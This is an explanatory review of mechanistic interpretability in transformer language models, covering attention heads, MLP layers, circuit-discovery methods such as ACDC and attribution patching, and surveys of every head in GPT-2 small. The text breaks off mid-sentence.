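# Mapping every attention head and MLP layer in a language model: methods, feasibility and limits

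## What a complete map would have to contain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its practitioners compare the work to recovering source code from a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person cannot read. Language models need this kind of study because nobody writes their inner workings. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do.

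Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design with two kinds of working parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. A complete map would state what each component does on every input and how the components combine to produce the output. Researchers use the word "map" for several kinds of result, most of which are much less complete.

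### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Researchers have long used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a test subject. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The list starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the text. Each of the model's 12 layers then adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

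$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP layer. The running vector is the residual stream. A layer can only add to it, so the one way to erase earlier information is to add its negative.

For GPT-2 small, the equation expresses the final vector as a sum of 157 terms (leaving out some constants): the starting vector, one term from each of the 144 heads and one from each of the 12 MLP layers. The model multiplies this sum by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because multiplication distributes over addition, an analyst can calculate how much each of the 157 terms contributed to the score of a token such as "Paris". The calculation is exact except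 for layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the model applies to each component's input and again to the final vector. It covers only direct effects on the score, whereas a head in layer 3 may matter mainly because a component in layer 9 uses its output.

The work of an attention head splits into two parts that one can study separately, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed. The query-key part fixes where the head looks. For the current position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including it, the head computes a score from the two residual-stream vectors, $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)/8$ in GPT-2 small, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output-value part fixes what the head moves. The matrix $W_V$ compresses each source vector from 768 numbers to 64, the head averages the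 results using the weights $A_{ij}$, and $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 numbers:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment on a model that has attention heads but no MLP layers. They imagine running the model once, recording every head's attention weights $A_{ij}$, and running it again with those weights frozen. The next-token scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinear behaviour came from computing the attention weights.

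An MLP layer works at one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream and passes it through a curve that flattens negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. The arithmetic is simpler than a head's, but these layers have proved harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had "much less success" with them and left them out of the models they analyzed.

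### An inventory, then and now

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists GPT-2 small as having 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which contain 36,864 neurons in total. That makes 156 components, few enough for one person to read a page on each.

Current models are far larger. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* model card, from August 2026, describes a model small enough for a good home computer, with 52 layers, 32 heads per layer and 19,968 neurons in each MLP layer. It is a dense model: every neuron takes part in processing every token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a much bigger one, a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, 896 small MLPs called experts, plus two shared ones, replace the single MLP layer, and a router picks 16 of the 896 for each token. The remaining layer has an ordinary MLP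 of 33,792 neurons, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Multiplying out gives these totals:

| | GPT-2 small (2019) | Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 52 | 93 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 6,656 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,664 | 8,928 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 1,038,336 | about 254 million |
| MLP neurons in use for one token | 36,864 | 1,038,336 | about 5.1 million |

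The components themselves have also changed. In Muse Glimmer, 16 heads share each set of keys and values, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), so its heads are less separate than those of GPT-2. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that carries a running summary forward, so they have no table of weights $A_{ij}$ to inspect. Kimi K3's November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps those 69 layers and replaces the attention mechanism in the other 24, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

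Kimi K3 also departs from the update equation, using a technique called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ under this technique as a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$ of the starting vector and the earlier layers' outputs, whereas GPT-2 adds them all at equal weight. To reduce overhead, Kimi K3 groups layers into blocks of 12 and weights the blocks. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the outputs themselves, so the strength of the link between two layers varies from token to token. Much of the analysis built on GPT-2 assumes that this strength is fixed.

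### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. If the test fails, the researcher goes back and chooses better parts or writes a better description.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that heads, MLP layers and neurons are poor units for the decomposition, even though the architecture already separates them. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as a neuron would if it fired on both Bible verses and the names of Python lists. Attention heads show the same mixing, and some representations seem to spread over several heads or layers. If so, accurate one-line descriptions of all 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small could still miss the real divisions of the computation.

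The favoured alternative unit is the feature, a direction in the model's activations that stands for one concept. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples as broad as "this text is Python code" and as narrow as "this token is in a news headline in a Reuters article". No one has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, which is a problem for using it as a unit of measurement.

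The usual explanation for why features fail to line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't all perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold only two perpendicular arrows, but it can hold three set 120 degrees apart. Turning on one arrow at strength 1 then produces a false reading of −0.5 along each of the others, which a unit that ignores negative values will discard. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers dispute how far superposition describes real models.

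If a model uses superposition, a sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing it. Researchers train this second, small network to rewrite the model's activation vector as a few active features. It might turn the 768 numbers at one position in GPT-2 small into 30 active features from a dictionary of 20,000, then rebuild the 768 numbers from those 30. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. A person can then read the texts that activate each feature and name it.

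That naming belongs to the description step, which covers what makes a part active and what its activity then causes. The simplest way to find what makes a part active is to collect the texts on which it responds most strongly and look for a common theme. This method yields only correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it tends to produce plausible themes even for directions chosen at random.

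Researchers measure a component's effects by intervening on it. In ablation, they set its output to zero or to its average and see what changes. If a model can no longer complete a phrase that appeared earlier in a text when one head's output is set to zero, that head contributes to the ability. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of saving a component's activation while the model processes "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The method doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

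Both kinds of intervention can push a model into internal states that no real text would produce, and its behaviour in those states may not reflect how it normally works. This is one reason for the validation step. Sharkey and colleagues criticise the field for regularly treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several interpretations that looked convincing but later proved false. In their account, a description becomes credible by predicting something its author did not use to write it.

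### Four things called a map

Some maps consist of a label for each component. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a table of labels for notable heads in GPT-2 small, with layers and heads numbered from zero. The top six features of head 1 in layer 0 all capture variants of the word "of". Head 5 in layer 5 is listed as an "induction head", a type that continues repeated sequences. Head 3 in layer 11 is listed as tracking long-range context, "possibly for output confidence calibration". These labels help researchers decide where to look, but they do not specify what a head does on text unlike the examples behind its label, or which later components use its output.

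A wiring diagram supplies the missing connections. Since every part writes to the residual stream and reads from it, one can multiply the output weights of an earlier part by the input weights of a later one and see how strongly the first could influence the second. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights". *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scores every such pair of writer and reader with the coefficient

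$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $W$ holds the writer's output weights, $R$ the reader's input weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero when the writer uses only directions that the reader ignores. The number of pairs grows fast: GPT-2 small has about 623 million possible links between neurons in different layers, and Muse Glimmer about 529 billion. A strong link in such a diagram is also only a possibility. The two parts may never be active on the same text.

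A circuit is more selective, covering only the parts and connections said to carry out one task. Rai and colleagues reproduce a small example with two heads, in which the model should continue "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" with "urs", the next fragment of the name. At the first "urs", an early head records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", a later head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. This explanation identifies the two heads, the link between them and why the link matters. Circuits in GPT-2 small have also been traced for larger tasks. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces one for picking the right name as indirect object, and *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) traces one for completing acronyms. Each circuit leaves open what its heads do outside its task.

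In the most demanding sense, a "map" is an account from which one can compute or predict the model's output. The weights already allow anyone to compute the output exactly, so the account must also be one that a person can use. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and could rewrite it entirely as a table of rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that token is here now, raise the score of this next token". They found "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in it, and compared their understanding to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression or a large database. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one matrix for one head had some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

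Even so, the rewritten form predicted behaviour that would otherwise be hard to explain. Because a head stores where it attends and what information it moves in separate matrices, one that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. A complete map of a large model would need to support this kind of inference throughout the model. It would contain labels and wiring, yield the circuit for any task, and be short enough to reason with.

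### Tests of completeness

The simplest measure is the share of components covered, but it depends heavily on what one counts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small as a routing mechanism that determines whether to modify what is already in the residual stream or leave it unchanged. That covers the layer if one counts whole components, but the paper interprets only 27 of its neurons, under one per cent, as a routing program, and about 3,040 "remain opaque".

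Coverage of inputs is harder to establish. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets one predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or achieve some other practical goal with it. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so any check can cover only a sample of its roughly 10 to the power 4,814 possible full-length inputs. The choice of sample can determine the result, since a label that fits news articles may fail on computer code. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model from Google, by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts they saw.

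Researchers also test how much of the model's performance survives when only the explained parts run. They ablate everything outside the proposed explanation, or replace the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoders were trained on task-specific data and by 40 per cent when they were trained on the full range of text.

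A high percentage of recovered performance can be misleading. Suppose a model's prediction error is 3.0, but rises to 10.0 when the studied parts are removed and is 3.35 when only the explained parts run. The explanation then "recovers" 95 per cent of the performance, although an increase of 0.35 in error may separate a good model from a much weaker one. Including more parts is also an easy way to raise the score, and an explanation that keeps the whole network recovers all the performance without explaining any of it. The percentage therefore means little without the size of the explanation.

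The last test is whether the map predicts the results of interventions that its makers have not yet tried, such as which later parts will change if a head is switched off, or which answer will appear if an activation is patched. Researchers went further with an image-recognition network, replacing the parts they believed detected curves with simple handmade substitutes. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a strong form of validation. These tests check faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model itself computes. Correct outputs alone cannot establish this. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition using Fourier transforms. Someone who described it as adding the two numbers and taking the remainder would predict its answers correctly, but could not predict the effect of changing one of its activations.

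## Studies that trace one behaviour or one head at a time

Some of the most detailed explanations of language models cover only a few components each. Researchers choose a behaviour that is easy to score, such as repeating a name from earlier in a sentence, and work out which heads produce it. Or they choose one head and work out what it does. A narrow target lets them check each step of the explanation by experiment but leaves most of the model undescribed.

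### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

The two heads that complete the name "Dursley" in the example above form an induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues worked out how such a circuit operates in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Given the tokens "fox jar pen fox", the circuit predicts "jar", in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "jar" now holds a record that the preceding token was "fox", and the stream at "pen" holds a record that it was "jar".
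2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the final "fox". It forms its keys from the records left by the previous-token head, so the query matches the key at "jar".
3. The softmax turns this match into attention. If the matching position scores 8 and the other three score 0, "jar" receives $e^8/(e^8+3)$, or 99.9 per cent, of the attention.
4. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "jar" as the next token.

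Leaving out layer normalisation and a constant, the part of the attention score that does this work is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \,\big(W'_O W'_V\, x_{j-1}\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the current token, $x_{j-1}$ is the vector for the token just before position $j$, and the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head. Training has shaped the product of these matrices so that the result is large when the two tokens are the same.

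If this account is right, the circuit should also work on random text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. When there was no earlier copy, they attended to the start of the text and did almost nothing. The weights also fit the account. The matrices that should match identical tokens and those that should copy them both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected, although Elhage and colleagues warn that this is an imperfect sign of copying.

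Even in this tiny model, most heads were not part of the circuit. Only one first-layer head significantly influenced heads in the second layer. The remaining heads roughly followed the simple rules that describe a one-layer model.

Induction heads also exist in much larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. It also notes that the original definition was vague and covered a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a task that required learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. When they set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller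 models fell to chance and the largest got much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. The induction heads were therefore necessary for that task, but the experiment doesn't show what else they do.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how a simplified version of the induction-head circuit forms in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters, and found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the input length.

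### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* applies the same kind of analysis to a task in ordinary English, using GPT-2 small, a model that was not designed for study. The right word to follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The researchers, from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two scores averaged 3.56.

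To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen target. With the final scores as the target, three heads stood out as helping the right answer: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head). The researchers then made the queries of those three heads the target, found four more heads that shaped them, and continued towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups:

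| Group | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also locates the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
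| Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Take over when the researchers switch off the name movers |

The researchers tested several of these descriptions separately. To check that name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also tested whether the early heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Altering the position information in those heads' output did at least 88 per cent as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names and keeping the positions did less than 8 per cent as much. So the early heads mostly pass on the position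 of the first "John".

The researchers then tested the circuit against three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with unrelated names. The gap between the two names' scores fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Minimality requires each head in the circuit to affect performance, at least when certain other heads are switched off. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original gap.

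Completeness was harder to establish. If the circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses for the task, then removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should affect them equally. The researchers therefore looked for sets that make

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

large, where $F$ is the average gap between the scores of the two names. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small values. A search that built the worst possible set one head at a time reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's gap. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. "Completeness" here refers only to this task. A circuit that passed the test perfectly could still leave out the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small, and would describe its own 26 only on sentences of this form.

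The faithfulness score also depends on parts that the study does not explain. The researchers never altered the MLP layers during these tests, so all 12 ran normally. In a separate check, the model still did well when they removed any one MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. They left the role of those layers to future work, along with layer normalisation and why S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

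The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new text. Since the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead caused no such errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

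### One head across all kinds of text

Two heads in the indirect-object circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right answer. The researchers guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what head 10.7 does on any text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

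Much of the evidence comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to a given token would change the head's effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They then gave the head's query a prediction of one token at a time and compared how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. In 95.7 per cent of cases, it attended most to the predicted token. These inputs were idealised, each containing information about a single token, and they acknowledge that the head's real inputs are messier.

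They therefore also tested the account on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the text that GPT-2 learned from. They built a stripped-down version of the head that could do nothing except copy suppression. At each position it could draw on only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it replaced the contribution of every other token with an average. From what remained, it kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own score. They compared this version with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

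$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Each $D$ is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions depart from the original's and is zero if they are identical. For example, if removing the head's direct effect gave a divergence of 0.010, the stripped-down head would give one of about 0.0023.

The 76.9 per cent therefore measures how much of one head's direct influence on the output survives, averaged over ordinary text. It is not the share of texts on which the explanation is correct, and it leaves out the head's effects through later components. The calculation also favours the explanation somewhat, because the real head's attention weights still determine how strongly the stripped-down head acts. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it is.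 The figure rose to 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the output most.

Even so, this test is much broader than the indirect-object study's, and it led to a revised description of the head. On sentences about Mary and John, head 10.7 seemed specialised for names. It also suppresses the continuation of repeated random sequences, so other researchers might have called it an "anti-induction" head. Copy suppression explains both behaviours. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can seem to run an algorithm specific to one task while doing something more general. They also found evidence of similar heads in other models, including GPT-2 medium, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

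### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that automates this patching. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives the output of every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count, including the connections into MLP layers and the final output. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, which is three more per head.

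The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour, matching "corrupted" prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts with the whole graph $H = G$ and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal passing along that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the predictions move. It deletes the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

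where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the current graph without that edge. Whatever survives is the proposed circuit. A person still has to work out what its heads do.

On the indirect-object task, one run of ACDC took eight minutes on a single graphics processor, using a simpler graph that merged each head's three inputs. It returned nine heads, all among the published 26. On another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all part of a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. But it tends to miss negative heads, such as 10.7, which work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues recovered these only with a much lower threshold, and the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included heads that the original study had not documented. The results also depended on the performance measure and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm visited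 the edges.

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of every edge at once. Their method, edge attribution patching, builds on an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ (the error measure for the task) is

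$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if one nudged the input to $v$. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a single backward pass then calculates the gradients for all components together. The method needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, after which every edge costs only a little arithmetic.

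The formula treats the loss as changing linearly as an activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one, which is often wrong. Suppose the score of the right answer equals some activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching it lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so edge attribution patching estimates no effect.

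Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. In the notation of the previous formula, they score an edge as

$$\frac{(z'_u - z_u)^\top}{m}\,\Big[\nabla_v L(x_1) + \dots + \nabla_v L(x_m)\Big], \qquad x_k = \tfrac{k}{m}\,z + \big(1 - \tfrac{k}{m}\big)\,z'$$

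where $x_k$ is one of $m$ blends, and $z$ and $z'$ are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts. They use $m = 5$. In the example above, if the activation moves evenly between 0 and 2, the five blends put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives an estimated drop of 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

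Each blend needs its own forward and backward pass, and the corrupted prompt needs one more forward pass. The last blend is the clean prompt itself, so a program can reuse it or run the clean prompt separately. For one batch of prompts on GPT-2 small, the three methods need approximately:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 32,500 | 0 |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
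| With integrated gradients ($m=5$) | 6 or 7 | 5 |

Estimating patching effects saves computation but loses some accuracy. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Their method still matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits in isolation on six tasks and found that those from the integrated-gradients version were at least as faithful as those from the plain version. Search methods can find different circuits even for the indirect-object task, the field's standard example. Circuits from both versions levelled off there at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while a circuit chosen by real patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

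The indirect-object circuit is also becoming less useful for testing automated researchers, because an AI agent that appears to discover it may be recalling it from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 described the circuit and gave head numbers from published work that it wrongly credited to Anthropic.

### The attempt on Chinchilla

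In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which tested whether hand analysis could work on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. They studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. On the multiple-choice questions they used, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. They studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter (A, B, C or D), not how it determines the answer.

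The basic tools worked. Of 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the 32 heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct label and copy it.

Explaining how those heads recognise the label was harder. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that these dimensions represented a general idea such as "second item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to use a mixture of list position and the particular letters. They wrote the mechanism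 as six lines of code but cautioned that the variable names were only approximately correct. They called their results noisy and sometimes contradictory, and they did not find most of the circuit before the final components.

They also asked for more automation because the manual work had been so laborious. Four members of the team followed up in 2024 with AtP*, one of several faster search methods that Hanna and colleagues list. Others began to build circuits out of features instead of whole heads and layers. Researchers also continued to study GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to that model and the indirect-object task, partly because new findings can be compared with the published circuit.

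### Why circuits do not add up to a map

Conmy and colleagues mention the hope of understanding whole models by describing all their circuits and how these combine. One obstacle is that researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. *Interpretability in the Wild* studies indirect object identification partly because a simple algorithm solves the task. Success in explaining such tasks is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour. Another obstacle is that nobody has a list of all the behaviours that a full set of circuits would need to cover.

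A circuit also depends on which prompts are compared, since patching doesn't detect what the prompts share. Both kinds of sentence in the indirect-object study call for a name at the end, so the circuit largely leaves out how the model determines that a name should come next. Lieberum and colleagues similarly chose not to study how Chinchilla recognises that it should answer with a letter.

Researchers also cannot simply merge the circuits they have found. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Every pair of circuits shared at least a quarter of their combined heads and MLP layers, but often only 5 to 15 per cent of their connections. Even a large overlap in components did not show that two tasks used the same mechanism. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" gems) shared 58 per cent of its components with the circuit for matching capitals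 to countries. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, where 1 is the score of the task's own circuit, and the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

A merged map would also need one description of each head that holds across tasks. Induction heads supply the next word in "fox jar pen fox", but in the indirect-object circuit they help to mark the position of a repeated name. The researchers did not work out how the heads do this.

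## Surveys that describe every head or every neuron

A survey starts from a list of the model's parts instead of a task. Researchers take every head or every neuron in turn, look at what it does across ordinary text or across the vocabulary, and write a description. They don't need to pick behaviours that look easy to explain, and each description is supposed to hold for all inputs. But with thousands of parts to cover, they can spend little time on each, so most descriptions have been tested much less than those of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit.

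### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers inspected every head in GPT-2 small by hand. They first trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 12 attention layers. Its input was the outputs of the layer's 12 heads laid side by side, 64 numbers from each, before the matrix $W_O$ expands them. Every feature therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

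$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head $k$. For each head, one of the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares. He looked for a common theme in the texts that activate them, the earlier tokens they draw on and the next tokens they favour.

The themes change with depth. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly deal with syntax, such as single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens. Layers 4 to 9 have more complex features, including families of related verbs, phrases that give reasons, and relationships of time and distance. Layer 10 still has some of these, while the last layer mainly makes grammatical adjustments and completes common pairs.

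For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 had features with no common theme, so the researchers estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic. The estimate depends on examining ten features per head and on one person's judgment of which features are related. Head 5.10, for example, had ten features that each track the topic of a text. It was classed as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but it could also be called a general "topic" head. The method could also miss polysemantic heads, since a head with ten related features may have an unrelated eleventh.

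The researchers confirmed some of the findings without using the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing the random characters at the end of a web address. The researchers built test prompts for each task and switched off the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Switching off 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

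They also used features to explain why layer 5 has two induction heads. Head 5.5 matches the current token to an earlier copy, while head 5.1 mostly requires at least the last two tokens to match. When they changed the second-to-last token in real examples of these longer matches, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

The autoencoders also helped explain how induction heads mark the position of the repeated name, a question the indirect-object study had left open. The features suggested that the heads record whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the induction layers' outputs with those from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of the gap between the two names'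 scores, compared with setting those outputs to zero. When the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

The survey gives little information about why a head attends where it does, because the autoencoders capture only what heads write, and do so imperfectly. Depending on the layer, their reconstructions recovered 76 to 99 per cent of the performance the model lost when the researchers set the layer's attention output to zero.

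### Reading a head's job from its weights

Describing a head from example texts is slow, and the result depends on the texts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that needs no text at all. For each head they compute

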